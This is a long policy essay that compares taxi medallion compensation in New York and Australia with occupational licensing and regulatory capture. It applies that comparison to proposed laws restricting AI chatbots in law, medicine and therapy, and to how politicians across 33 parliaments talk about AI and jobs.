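By the end of 2024 the programme, including de Blasio's original version, had wiped out $473 million of debt for 2,042 owners, an average of $232,000 each, according to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Office of Financial Stability Annual Report 2024*. The city had paid $65.8 million in grants. Most of the relief had come by 17 January 2023, four months after the first loans closed, when the total was $356 million, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Adams, TLC, Senator Schumer Celebrates $350 Million in Debt Relief Delivered*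 (2023).

Lenders could not otherwise have collected all of the $473 million they gave up. The average medallion sold for about $137,000 in May 2022. A lender that repossessed one would have had the medallion's value, plus whatever it could collect from a driver who was often close to bankruptcy. Under the programme, it received $30,000 in cash and a city-guaranteed loan of $170,000. The grants and the guarantee were meant to help drivers, but they also made the lender's remaining claim worth more than the medallion.

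Marblegate said the programme gave lenders steadier payments and gave drivers a way to own their medallions outright, and it could have done both. The city could not force lenders to accept less, so it had to offer them something. It might have offered less if it had tied the ceiling to the medallion's market price.

The guarantee has already become costly for the city. In February 2025 the head of the TLC, David Do, told the city council that owners of 419 medallions in the enhanced programme, about a fifth of the total, were at least 90 days behind on their payments (citymeetings.nyc, *Overview and impact of the Taxi Medallion Owner Relief Program*, 2025). If each medallion carried the full $170,000 of debt and sold for $100,000, the shortfall would be $29 million, more than half of the $50 million that the city had set aside. The real figure should be lower, because some loans were smaller.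 Do said the city had always expected some owners to default once it guaranteed the loans. For a driver who owes far more than the medallion is worth, being able to default without losing a house may be the most valuable part of the deal.

### Drivers whose lenders refused

An owner could join only if the lender agreed, and Do said lenders' refusals were the most common reason applicants failed. The union estimated in 2024 that 250 to 400 drivers had missed out. One of them was Dorothy LeConte, who had driven for more than 35 years and taken part in the protests. Her lender, S & R Medallion, offered to settle her debt for $130,000 in cash. Otherwise she would still owe more than $200,000.

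S & R's manager, Alex Korenkov, told Schisgall that the company would not tie itself down "for 25 years with no way out". Other lenders had bought the loans at a discount and wanted a quick return. After a campaign by the union and nearly 70 elected officials, one of these lenders, OSK, announced in March 2022 that it planned to take part. Two months later it sued the union over its protests. It then withdrew the suit but never joined the enhanced programme.

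Lenders could also make more by refusing the deal when a driver was still paying. Dawood Mian, who runs the trade newsletter AutoMarketplace, asked why a lender would accept if its borrowers were paying $3,000 a month. The programme would cut that payment by $1,766, so the $30,000 grant would cover only 17 months of the difference. A lender had much more reason to accept if the borrower was about to default. The programme therefore tended to miss drivers who had kept up their payments by working longer hours. Lorenzo Ponce, 60, was driving seven days a week to pay OSK, and he still owed it more than $400,000 on a medallion he bought in 2009.

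The union tried to get around the refusals by finding new lenders, who would buy out the old loans at a discount and put the new ones into the programme. But the city had closed the programme in December 2024. The union's director estimated in May 2025 that 200 to 215 loans remained, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Testimony by Bhairavi Desai, Executive Director of New York Taxi Workers Alliance* (2025). The drivers who owed them could no longer get the grant or the guarantee, even if the union found a new lender. Keeping the programme open for these few loans would have cost the city about $6 million in grants, though it would also have rewarded lenders for holding out.

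### Lease drivers got almost nothing

Payment usually required owning a licence or a medallion. South Australia made an exception for people who leased a licence, paying them A$50 a week for up to 11 months, or about A$2,400. They received A$1.1 million of the A$32.1 million the state spent. Queensland split its hardship payments of A$9,000 per taxi licence evenly between the owner and the operator. Drivers who rented a cab by the shift could expect nothing from either of these schemes or from New York's debt relief.

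Defenders of these schemes can say that a lease driver had no asset to lose and could switch to an app. Some governments also helped lessees by cutting fees. Western Australia sharply reduced the fees on plates it leased out, and Canberra cut the yearly fee for a government taxi licence from A$20,000 to A$5,000. Defenders can also argue that owners are easier to compensate, because a government has a register of licence owners but no reliable record of what each driver used to earn.

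How much Australian drivers lost is uncertain. Victoria's trade association said that some drivers' incomes had halved, and blamed a large increase in cars competing for about the same number of passengers. The transport department, however, counted 131 per cent more trips in 2018–19 than three years earlier. The committee accepted that drivers were earning less but thought it too early to judge the trend. If drivers' losses were as small as those that Abraham and colleagues found in the United States, paying owners first was reasonable. But the governments left drivers' losses out of the compensation schemes without measuring them first.

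### Riders paid, and owners waited

Australian governments put the levy on booking companies and taxi operators, but riders were likely to bear most of it. Western Australia's transport department thought it "probable" that companies would pass the cost on through higher fares. Uber reasonably objected that Victoria's original A$2 charge was too large a share of a short fare, since it would add 20 per cent to a A$10 ride.

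The case for charging riders is that they got cheaper rides and shorter waits when the cap ended, while taxpayers who never take a taxi did not. But some of those riders had already paid higher fares because of the cap, and were now paying to compensate the people who had bought the right to charge those fares. A government that sold licences at high prices had also kept the proceeds, and could have returned part of the money from general revenue. New York paid its grants from public funds, but they came to less than a tenth of what the city was said to have made from medallions.

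Late payments cannot reverse the losses owners take while they wait. Nelthorpe recalled a family who sold their house under pressure from their bank before they came to his service, and he had no doubt that earlier advice would have saved it. In New York, hundreds of medallion owners had filed for bankruptcy before the city offered any grants. The Northern Territory avoided much of this problem because it had bought back its taxi licences in 1999 and leased them out by the year, so taxi owners there had far less to lose when ride-hail arrived.

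New York is now trying to settle compensation before an occupation disappears. Its council has voted to close the horse-carriage trade by June 2028, and the mayor's plan offers 200 drivers and stable hands career training, tuition help and introductions to employers (Kriegstein, 2026, *Mamdani's plan to wind down carriage horse industry takes shape*). The city would also arrange buybacks of carriage medallions. Unlike the taxi programme, the plan covers workers who don't own medallions. But John Samuelsen, international president of the workers' union, warned that the city could quickly abandon the proposals if it ran short of money, and the union still intends to sue.

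## Regulatory capture, from taxi commissions to professional licensing

Governments compensated taxi owners for losing a rule that had kept competitors out, though the rule may never have helped passengers. Regulatory capture means that a regulator serves the industry or profession it oversees at the public's expense, and caps on taxi numbers are often suspected of being an example. Critics now make the same accusation against laws that would stop AI from doing the work of lawyers, doctors and therapists.

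### Stigler's theory

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but scholars who write about capture almost always cite him.

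Stigler thought an industry could want four things from a government: money, control over who may enter, rules that hold back substitutes, and fixed prices. New York's taxi trade had the last three. The city capped medallions, kept booked cars from picking up street hails, and set the fares.

A cash subsidy is often less attractive to an industry than it looks, because it draws newcomers who take a share. Stigler's example was the quota on oil imports, which cost Americans about $5 billion a year in higher prices. Cash payments of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the oil industry, but refiners would have had to share them with every new refinery. A subsidy for each cab would likewise have attracted more cabs, while a cap on their number kept the gain with existing owners.

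Voters seldom notice such favours because each one costs them little, but a politician who refuses them to ten large industries makes ten determined opponents.

The terms of a rule can reveal its purpose. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000 pounds of cargo if they served two or more railway stations, and to 14,000 pounds if they served only one. The same load does the same damage to a road either way, but only a truck running between stations competes with the railway, which suggests that the lower limit was meant to protect railways.

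Stigler's evidence on professions was weaker. He expected states to license an occupation earlier where it had more members and where more of them worked in large cities, because both would help them organise. He made 22 estimates for 11 occupations, and nine were statistically significant, all in the direction he expected. He admitted the results were "not robust". Carrigan and Coglianese add that the same pattern would appear if states were protecting the public, since customers in a big city with many practitioners have the most trouble telling good ones from bad.

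### Telling capture from agreement

A regulator can agree with an industry because the industry is right. If a city makes restaurants refrigerate meat, careful restaurants gain an advantage over careless ones, and diners are safer too. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) therefore does not treat an industry's gain as proof of capture. Under its definition, an industry captures regulation when its intentional actions consistently or repeatedly direct regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone alleging capture has to defend an account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry's efforts plausibly caused part of the move.

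Some famous evidence fails to meet this demanding standard. In an 1892 letter, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways, because the commission would come to see things the railways' way. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it shows only that Olney expected capture.

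Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a completely new system. Under weak capture, industry influence makes regulation worse, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Drug approval may be an example of weak capture. Few patients would want untested drugs, but the economist Sam Peltzman observes that large drug companies can afford the required trials much more easily than small ones, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022).

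Four tests help to apply these ideas to a particular rule:

- **Who asked for it?** A request from incumbents is a reason for suspicion, though incumbents may also know the dangers of the trade best.
- **Who sits on the body that applies it?** Members who compete with the people they regulate have a conflict of interest.
- **Does it fit a harm that somebody has shown?** The Texas limit on trucks did not fit damage to roads.
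- **Would a lighter rule do?** If so, the extra restriction needs another explanation.

A charge of regulatory capture needs evidence that an industry or profession influenced a rule and that its influence harms the public. Requests for the rule and seats on the regulator's board are evidence of influence. A rule that fits its stated purpose poorly suggests harm, as does a less restrictive rule that regulators could have used instead.

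### Taxi caps and ride-hail rules

New York's 1937 cap does fairly well on these tests. Transport companies wanted it, but striking drivers had also demanded relief. Elected aldermen passed it, and the poverty and overcrowding they cited were real. The clearest objection is that they could have chosen a lighter rule, by setting an end date or forbidding the sale of licences.

By 2013 the cap was much harder to defend. The city had grown, and buyers were willing to pay over $1 million for a medallion, which implied that many more cabs could have operated profitably. Congestion could not justify the cap either, because nobody limited the number of black cars and other booked vehicles on the same streets. A charge for driving in busy areas would have been a better way to address congestion.

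This may still not have been capture. The transitional gains trap can preserve a cap even if no official favours the trade, because repeal would ruin people who paid full price for their medallions. The city also had its own reason to keep medallions scarce, since it was selling them. That was a serious conflict of interest, but under Carpenter and Moss's definition it counts as capture only if the taxi trade brought it about. Federal inspectors also found violations at medallion lenders and chose not to penalise them. That looks more suspicious, but leniency alone doesn't show that the lenders influenced the inspectors.

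Newcomers can capture regulators too. Virginia's transport secretary overruled the department that had ordered Uber to stop operating, and Texas overrode Austin's fingerprint rule. In both places, the companies asked for the change, and officials above those enforcing the rule granted it. It is less certain that the public lost in Texas, because the state kept other background checks and nobody had shown that fingerprinting made rides safer.

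A rule that companies helped to write can also pass the tests. In 2015 Uber, Lyft and several large insurers agreed on a model insurance bill and offered it to state legislatures. It required cover while a driver has the app on and is waiting for a request. A fatal crash in San Francisco had exposed this gap in insurance. The companies wanted the bill because uncertainty was bad for business, but it also addressed a harm that had already occurred.

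Uber's more recent proposal that robotaxi operators in New Jersey must also supply human drivers comes closer to Stigler's theory, because Uber already has the drivers and Waymo does not. Uber once fought a limit on entry, but this requirement would create one that benefits it. A charge on robotaxi trips could pay to help drivers adjust without protecting Uber from competition.

### How a medallion differs from a professional licence

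An occupational licence is a personal permission to practise. Like a medallion, it keeps people out, but it does so by requiring proof of qualification.

| | New York medallion | Typical US occupational licence |
|---|---|---|
| Can the holder sell it? | Yes | No |
| Is the number fixed? | Yes, by law | No, though training places may be scarce |
| Who governs it? | The city council and the TLC | Usually a state board made up mostly of practitioners; courts for lawyers |
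| What does it reserve? | Street hails | Tasks, such as giving legal advice to a client |
| What does it protect? | The income of those who hold one | Clients who cannot judge the work, and practitioners' income |

Supply can be tight without a legal cap, as it is in medicine. Between 1980 and 2025 the US population grew by 50 per cent, but first-year places at medical schools awarding the MD degree grew by only 34 per cent, according to figures from the economists Joshua Gottlieb and Sean Nicholson cited by the blog Conversable Economist. Places per person therefore fell by about 11 per cent, while the number of older patients more than doubled. In 2025 there were 2.3 applicants for each place. The count leaves out osteopathic schools, which also train physicians, but the United States still has 2.7 practising physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.8 in the OECD, a group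 of mostly rich countries.

The last row of the table matters most for AI. In New York, the medallion limited competition, while a separate driver's licence, which app drivers also needed, covered competence. Passengers who switched to the apps therefore kept that check on their drivers. A lawyer's or doctor's single licence both limits competition and checks competence. Letting AI work without one removes the check along with the limit, so the taxi precedent is a poor guide to whether clients would be safe.

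### How licensing spread and what it does

*The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025, revised June 2026) provides the best evidence on how licensing began. It records when each state began to regulate more than 250 occupations between 1870 and 2020. The share of the workforce in occupations that require a licence rose from about 5 per cent in 1950 to over 20 per cent.

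Safety explains part of the pattern. States were more likely to license an occupation, and did so earlier, if mistakes could seriously hurt customers or if the work was complex. Over time, licensing spread to jobs where the case for protecting consumers was weaker.

Incumbents' interests explain another part. The economists tested this using European immigration in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Immigrants tended to settle where others from the same country already lived, and different groups favoured different trades, so some occupations in some states faced far more new competition than others for reasons unrelated to local licensing politics. States were more likely to regulate the occupations facing this competition.

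Across nine major occupations, the chance that a state regulated the work also rose by more than 20 percentage points within five years of practitioners founding a state association. Practitioners may have founded some associations because a licensing law already looked achievable, which would exaggerate the effect. Founding a national association made no detectable difference, as one would expect if lobbying took place in state capitals.

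Carollo and colleagues also tracked two lighter forms of regulation. Certification reserves a job title but lets anyone do the work, and registration requires practitioners to sign up without proving any skill. States eventually replaced more than half of these policies with full licensing, and they seldom repealed a licensing requirement. Certification or registration may therefore be a step toward licensing.

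Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, compared occupations that some states license and others do not. They estimated that licensing raised wages, reduced employment and caused a net loss equal to 12 per cent of the total benefit that workers and consumers get from the occupation. Consumers were willing to pay more for licensed work, which offset 80 per cent of the higher prices. If a licence adds $10 to a bill, the customer values the service about $8 more and ends up about $2 worse off. Workers bore 70 per cent of the loss, because higher wages repaid only 60 per cent of what the required training cost them. Late medallion buyers were in a similar position, since they also paid heavily to enter a protected market.

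Other economists doubt that licensing improves quality at all. Miron (2026) says the evidence does not support the claim that licensing keeps out poor providers, citing Janna Johnson's 2026 *Journal of Economic Perspectives* survey of research on US licensing. The Cato Institute, which favours deregulation, published his *Freeing Workers to Work*. The two positions are compatible, since customers may pay extra for a licence they trust, whether or not the work is better. Neither settles much about doctors or lawyers, because every state licenses them, leaving no unlicensed state to compare.

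### Dentists and teeth whitening

In 2015 the US Supreme Court decided a clear case of professionals using a licensing board against competitors. North Carolina dentists had complained that non-dentists were whitening teeth at low prices, often at mall kiosks. The state's dental board had six dentists, one hygienist and one consumer, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners*. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering the non-dentists and their suppliers to stop, saying that whitening was dentistry and that unlicensed dentistry was a crime, according to Horty Springer's *N.C. State Bd. of Dental Exam'rs v. F.T.C. (Summary)*. It also encouraged mall operators to evict the kiosks, SCOTUSblog reported.

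The board's conduct fails every test. Competitors asked the board to act and held most of its seats. The court noted that most of the complaints were about price and few mentioned harm to customers. If whitening did carry risks, the state could have set hygiene standards for the kiosks.

The Federal Trade Commission accused the board of breaking competition law. The board replied that it was part of the state and therefore immune. The court ruled six to three that a board controlled by active members of the occupation has that immunity only if the state actively supervises it. *Opinion analysis* (Fraser, 2015) called the decision a setback to an increasingly common form of regulation.

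The dental ruling still allows a state legislature to pass a law that restricts competition, so a profession that persuades legislators to ban a rival service has little to fear from it. A board that wants to act against AI by sending letters has more reason to be careful.

Practitioners still run most licensing boards. Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor who observed boards in Tennessee, described one case in Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025). A programmer was selling schools and hospitals an AI system that recognised the faces of people they wanted to keep out. The state's board for alarm installers decided that this was close enough to installing alarms to require a licence. He said the months he would have needed to get one effectively ended his business because competitors caught up, though he might have lost to them anyway.

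Allensworth thinks such boards are expert in their profession but know little about the effects of regulation. If so, a board can block a new technology without meaning to protect anyone's income. Carpenter and Moss would not call that capture, because it lacks intent, but the programmer would be just as badly off as under capture.

### New York's S7263

In New York, the four tests give different results for two versions of the same bill. State senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced S7263 in April 2025. New York already makes it an offence to practise medicine, law and many other professions without a licence. The bill extended that idea to chatbots by barring companies from letting them give any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would count as unauthorized practice if a person gave it. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action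 Against Chatbot Proprietors*, this text would let anyone harmed sue, and a company could not escape liability by telling users they were talking to a machine.

The first draft, *Assembly Bill A6545A* (New York State Senate, 2025), had come from the Assembly a month earlier. It banned chatbots from giving "any medical or psychological advice" but did not mention the practice of law, which the Senate's version added.

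Gonzalez defended the bill as holding machines to the same standard as people. In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (2026), she cited chatbots that had given users false medical licence numbers, and said people could still ask for general information as long as the chatbot did not present itself as a licensed professional.

Critics replied that the text contained no such limit. Suppose a chatbot tells a tenant that it is an AI with no law licence, then correctly answers a question about how much notice a landlord must give before an eviction. A court could still have found the answer "substantive" legal advice, even though the chatbot had not impersonated a lawyer. Oliver Roberts, a law professor who also runs an AI company, made this objection in Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026). He expected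 companies to disable useful features, which would hurt people who cannot afford a lawyer and could be a windfall for lawyers. The Business Council of New York State warned in *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)* that the wording might even stop a doctor from using AI to draft clinical notes. Clark reported in *NY Chatbot Bill Drawing Tech Resistance* (2026) that the Consumer Technology Association, which represents more than 1,200 companies, also opposed the bill.

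The bill's original text was far from Gonzalez's stated aim. The Senate amended the bill on 26 May 2026, and the new text in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) is much closer to that aim.

| | Original S7263 | Amended S7263 |
|---|---|---|
| What a company may not do | Let a chatbot give substantive advice that would be unauthorized practice by a person | Knowingly let a chatbot impersonate a professional in a way that would be unlawful for a person |
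| Who can sue | Anyone harmed | The attorney general |
| What the company risks | Damages, plus legal fees if the violation was wilful | Up to $15,000 a day, a court order to stop and other remedies |
| Is it a defence to tell users they are talking to an AI? | No | No |
| Developers that only license the technology to others | Exempt | Exempt |

Like a licence, the original bill reserved legal and medical advice for professionals. The amended bill is closer to certification, because it mainly protects the professional's title. A chatbot could explain eviction law, but a company could not knowingly let it pose as "your attorney". The amended bill also excuses a company when a user deliberately defeats its safeguards to make the chatbot impersonate a professional.

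#### Applying the tests

Nothing in the record shows that a profession asked for the bill, but professions did influence it. The sponsors' memorandum cited a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots posing as therapists. A committee of the New York State Bar Association supported the bill but wanted it narrowed. Its *Memorandum in Support* (2026) objected to covering fields as different as optometry and interior design, and urged legislators to start with the professions where health, safety or constitutional rights were most at risk. A profession trying to keep AI out of its work would be unlikely to ask for a narrower bill unless it expected to remain covered, as lawyers probably would.

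The amended bill gives enforcement to New York's attorney general, an elected official, rather than to a licensing board. This avoids the conflict of interest in the dental case. The original bill relied on private lawsuits, so lawyers would have earned fees from enforcing a ban that also protected their work.

The amended text also fits the harm Gonzalez described, since false licence numbers are a form of impersonation. The original text went much further and included no evidence that honest, clearly labelled advice was causing harm across all the professions it covered.

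It is harder to say whether an even lighter rule would be enough. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and to stop claiming that its AI service worked like a human lawyer, according to the law firm Dechert. The commission used existing consumer law, but DoNotPay had made those claims in its own marketing. When a chatbot invents a licence number in a private conversation, no employee has written the claim, so a specific duty to prevent such inventions would add something to existing law.

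#### The exemption for developers

Both versions exempt a developer that only licenses its chatbot technology to another company. Roberts argued that this made the bill too narrow where it matters most, because the developer often controls how the system behaves. His example, ChatGPT, is only partly right, because OpenAI runs ChatGPT for the public itself and would be liable as its operator. The exemption would protect OpenAI if a housing charity licensed its technology to build an advice service for tenants. The charity would face the penalties, though it had not trained the model and might have little power to correct it.

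Large companies can also bear the penalties more easily. A violation that lasted a full year could cost almost $5.5 million, which would close most charities but would be a minor expense for a leading AI developer. Peltzman made the same point about drug trials. The companies that benefit don't need to lobby for this advantage, and nobody has shown that AI developers asked for the exemption.

#### What happened to the bill

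The Senate's technology committee advanced S7263 by a 6–0 vote in February 2026, according to StateScoop. The bill was ready for a full Senate vote from early March, but the Senate never held one. On 5 June, ten days after the amendment, the Senate sent the bill to its Rules Committee, where it had also ended the 2025 session. LegiScan's record of the bill, *NY S07263* (2025), still listed it there in September. The Assembly's version reached its final stage on 1 June but went no further. The bill has not become law, and it will lapse when the two-year session ends in December unless legislators return to pass it.

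The legislature did pass another of Gonzalez's chatbot bills that June. It protects minors from chatbots that simulate emotion to create false companionship or offer unsupervised therapy, according to City & State's *It was a pretty good year for regulating AI in New York* (2026). Levy (2026) reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that Governor Hochul signed it on 28 October and that it takes effect on 1 January.

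### The safety case, and what other states have done

The argument for restricting AI in licensed work starts with the client's lack of expertise. Someone who asks whether a chest pain is serious usually cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, and the harm from a bad one may be irreversible. A faulty chatbot can also repeat one mistake to thousands of people before anybody notices, whereas an incompetent doctor sees a limited number of patients.

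Better AI would answer only part of this argument. Licensed professionals owe duties to their clients, such as confidentiality, and a board can end their careers if they break them. Even if a chatbot gave more accurate advice than the average doctor, it would have no licence for a board to revoke, so the law would have to hold some company responsible for its mistakes, as S7263 tried to do.

The danger is clearest in therapy. The psychologists' association warned federal regulators that chatbots built to reinforce a user's thinking could drive vulnerable people to harm themselves or others. Psychologists compete with those chatbots for clients, but their warning may still be correct. Economists call this kind of alliance "Baptists and bootleggers", after the Baptists who supported bans on alcohol on moral grounds and the bootleggers who supported them because they sold liquor illegally.

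The case for restricting AI legal services is weaker where people would probably get no help otherwise. Allensworth gives the example of a contract for funeral services, which only lawyers could previously write for a client and ChatGPT can now write in moments. She regards the cheaper service as a gain for people who cannot afford legal help. A fair test of harm would compare a chatbot's advice with the help the user would otherwise have received, and many tenants facing eviction receive none.

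State legislatures have mostly acted where the danger looks greatest. Dechert reports that Nevada, Illinois and Tennessee have restricted AI in mental health care, while a Virginia bill that resembled the original S7263 and covered many professions never got out of committee. Illinois's law of August 2025 forbids AI to conduct therapy or make treatment decisions, but lets licensed therapists use it for administrative work. The state's association of social workers backed the law, which makes it somewhat suspect when judged by who asked for it, but it addresses a harm that people outside the profession also fear.

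Utah chose a lighter rule to address the same harm. Its 2025 law allows mental health chatbots but requires operators to tell users they are talking to AI and bars operators from selling users' health information. If users in Utah fare no worse than those in Illinois, the Illinois ban will be difficult to justify as protection for users.

Utah has gone further with prescriptions. By January 2026 it had agreed to let Doctronic, a health start-up, use AI to renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions without a doctor approving each one. The pilot is part of a state programme that temporarily relaxes rules for companies testing AI. It covers about 190 common drugs and excludes riskier ones such as opioid painkillers.

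The question of who requested a rule applies to Utah's pilot as much as to a ban. A company that stood to profit requested the exemption, and the state office that granted it exists partly to encourage AI businesses. But the pilot could plausibly help patients, who may miss doses while waiting for a prescription renewal. Doctors also review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, which gives the state a record of the system's errors before it operates on its own. New York's original bill would have banned the same service without anyone collecting that evidence.

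## Who sides with whom over AI and professional jobs

The law protected taxi owners too, and Uber still took many of their passengers. Many people expect professionals to hold out longer against AI. Anton Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, an essay on the politics of AI-driven job loss, mentions one common reason, which is that it would be illegal for AI to carry out certain legal tasks. The full argument has four premises:

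1. Professionals are organised, through bodies that write or influence their own rules.
2. The law requires a licensed person to approve the work.
3. Clients will not leave for an unlicensed service as passengers left taxis.
4. The firms and hospitals that employ professionals share their interest in keeping AI out.

If all four were true, an AI company would have neither the loyal customers nor the willing workers that Uber used against the taxi trade.

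### Lawyers are organised, though not against AI

Florida and Alabama, like many US states, require lawyers to join the state bar and pay dues, which largely solves the problem Olson described, of members who let others pay.

Bar associations have used this strength mainly to tell lawyers how to use AI. In October 2026, delegates approved the New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a 96-page document on matters such as competence, fees and checking AI's work. Alabama's bar encouraged its members to adopt AI, according to Law360's *Ala. State Bar Sets Guidance For Atty AI Use, Billing*. A California bill explicitly addresses lawyers' use of generative AI, which few states have done, according to Carolino's *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use* (2026).

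The Florida Bar has proposed stricter limits. Under its draft advisory opinion, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do anything that calls for a lawyer's own judgment (Robert, 2026, *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*). That would keep some tasks for people but not keep AI out of law firms.

Members of a bar also have opposing interests. A partner who owns a share of the firm can gain from cheaper drafting, while a junior lawyer whose job is drafting may lose by it. Both can agree to keep certain tasks reserved for lawyers, much as fleet owners and lease drivers could agree on a cap. They are less likely to agree on how many lawyers a firm should employ.

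Programmers have no licensing body like the lawyers' bar, and few belong to a union. Hollywood screenwriters aren't licensed either, but they struck for almost five months in 2023 and won contract limits on how studios could use AI. They already had a strong union and a few large employers to bargain with, whereas programmers work for thousands of unrelated companies.

### A signature protects the person who signs

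Much legal work does require a lawyer's approval, and the profession wants to keep it that way. In August 2026 a New York City Bar committee concluded that AI "may assist legal work but cannot substitute for professional legal judgment", according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. California's Senate Bill 903 would similarly require a licensed professional to validate AI-generated mental health advice, according to So's *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots* (2026).

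But a rule requiring a lawyer to sign off on work does not guarantee that lawyers will spend as many hours on it. Suppose a dispute takes 40 hours, with junior lawyers spending 36 on research and drafting and a partner spending four on review. If AI does the research and drafting and the partner needs six hours to check it, the firm can follow the rule while cutting lawyers' time by 85 per cent. It would then need nearly seven times as many disputes to keep the same people busy.

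A rule that only lawyers may sign legal documents would protect them as a group from AI. It might also seem to let partners collect rent on the right to sign, as owners did on taxi medallions, but without a cap on the number of lawyers, they would still compete with each other on fees. A junior who lost a drafting job could still sign documents, and could set up alone and undercut the old firm.

Leicht doubts that rules requiring human approval will last. He thinks they look too much like the bureaucratic hurdles that voters and politicians already dislike, and that whoever keeps them will lose out to competitors. The comparison to bureaucracy is weaker for a court filing than for an office form, because a client can lose a case over a bad filing. Most software needs no licensed person's approval, so an employer who asks a programmer to review AI-written code can drop that requirement whenever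 the code seems good enough.

### Clients can keep their lawyers and buy less

A passenger could try Uber for one ride and lose little if it went badly. A company facing a $50 million lawsuit has much more to lose, and it wants a lawyer it can sue and a regulator can discipline. Such clients will probably keep using human lawyers. A tenant who could never afford a lawyer doesn't have one to replace, so AI can serve that tenant without taking a client from anyone.

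Clients in the middle, such as a company with its own legal staff, might draft routine contracts with AI and send only the difficult clauses to an outside firm. The company would still use the firm, but the firm would bill fewer hours.

Rules on fees also pass some of the savings to clients. The New York State Bar has told lawyers not to bill for time that AI saved them or that they spent learning a new AI tool, according to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*. If AI cuts a task billed at $400 an hour from ten hours to three, the bill falls from $4,000 to $1,200, which gives the client a good reason to stay but reduces the firm's revenue by $2,800.

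### Law firms and hospitals are buyers of AI

The firm in that example has a reason to adopt AI slowly. If it charged a fixed fee of $4,000 instead, it could keep the saving, as long as the fee remained reasonable, and would want to use AI wherever it worked. Whether a law firm sides with its junior lawyers therefore depends partly on how it charges. Almost any firm would oppose an AI company that sold legal advice directly to its clients, but that is a separate dispute from how many people the firm employs. Taxi fleets did not have this choice about staffing in 2014, because a cab earned nothing without a driver.

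Similarly, a hospital that cannot fill its vacancies may buy AI with its doctors' support, because the software takes over notes and messages they don't want to write. If the hospital later decides it can manage with fewer doctors, it and the doctors will find that they wanted different things from the software.

AI companies can exploit this by selling to professionals, much as Uber ended up working with licensed firms in Germany. California's therapy bill would push AI companies to do the same, since they would need licensed partners.

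A programmer's employer has no reserved work to defend and keeps any savings from AI. Computer programmers are among the occupations most exposed to AI, according to Anthropic's research on AI use, which the political economist Andrew Hall cites in Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*.

Lawyers can probably keep the tasks reserved for them longer than taxis kept their passengers, because bar associations are strong and legal mistakes can do serious harm. Lawyers who mainly draft documents get much less protection from this. Programmers would have to ask legislators for protection, and few national politicians have been offering it.

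### What politicians in 33 countries propose

Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, studied 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used word lists in many languages to find 19,411 speeches that might concern AI or automation. They then used a language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to classify each of these speeches in its original language, and 5,317 connected the technology with work.

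For each of those, the model recorded whether the speaker presented AI as a threat to work, an opportunity or both, and which one or two responses the speaker favoured. The researchers did not give it the speaker's party or their own hypotheses. To check the results, a researcher coded 538 speeches by hand. The model agreed with the researcher 97.8 per cent of the time on whether a speech concerned AI and work. It scored 0.88 on identifying the favoured responses, where 1 would mean it found every label the researcher chose and added no others. It scored 0.83 on a second set, which the researchers deliberately made difficult.

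| Response | What it includes | Share of mentions | Largest topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | Support for firms, infrastructure, public use of AI | 55.2% | Growth and national investment |
| Regulation and restriction | Safeguards, worker consultation, bans, robot taxes | 21.8% | Copyright, creative work and the media |
| Training | Reskilling, education | 20.6% | Retraining employees |
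| Compensation | Income support, shorter hours, basic income | 2.3% | Income support and safety nets |

Politicians seem even less interested in saving jobs than the figure for regulation suggests. In an exploratory breakdown, safeguards against displacement made up 27 per cent of the regulation category, or about 6 per cent of all responses. Compensation came up only 125 times in more than three years.

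Parties differed more in how they described AI than in how often they discussed it. About nine in ten radical-left speeches with a clear view of AI called it a threat to work, and regulation was that group's main response. Greens also tended to see AI as a threat but were evenly split between regulating and promoting it. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally and, on balance, favoured adoption. Liberals, conservatives and Christian democrats mostly spoke of opportunity.

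The radical right also mentioned AI's opportunities more often than its threats, which is surprising because earlier research found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for radical-right parties. Between 80 and 86 per cent of speeches from the radical right and the three mainstream groups mentioned opportunity, and around a third mentioned a threat. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that radical-right parties find it easier to talk about national strength and falling behind rivals than about workplace regulation. If so, a displaced professional can't assume that a populist party will be an ally. Parties in government were friendlier to AI than parties in opposition, after allowing for party type, country and year.

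The tiny share for compensation resembles the taxi case, where governments seriously discussed payment only after owners had lost money. That share does not show that governments will refuse to pay later, and Chueri and Törnberg say that visible job losses could bring compensation back.

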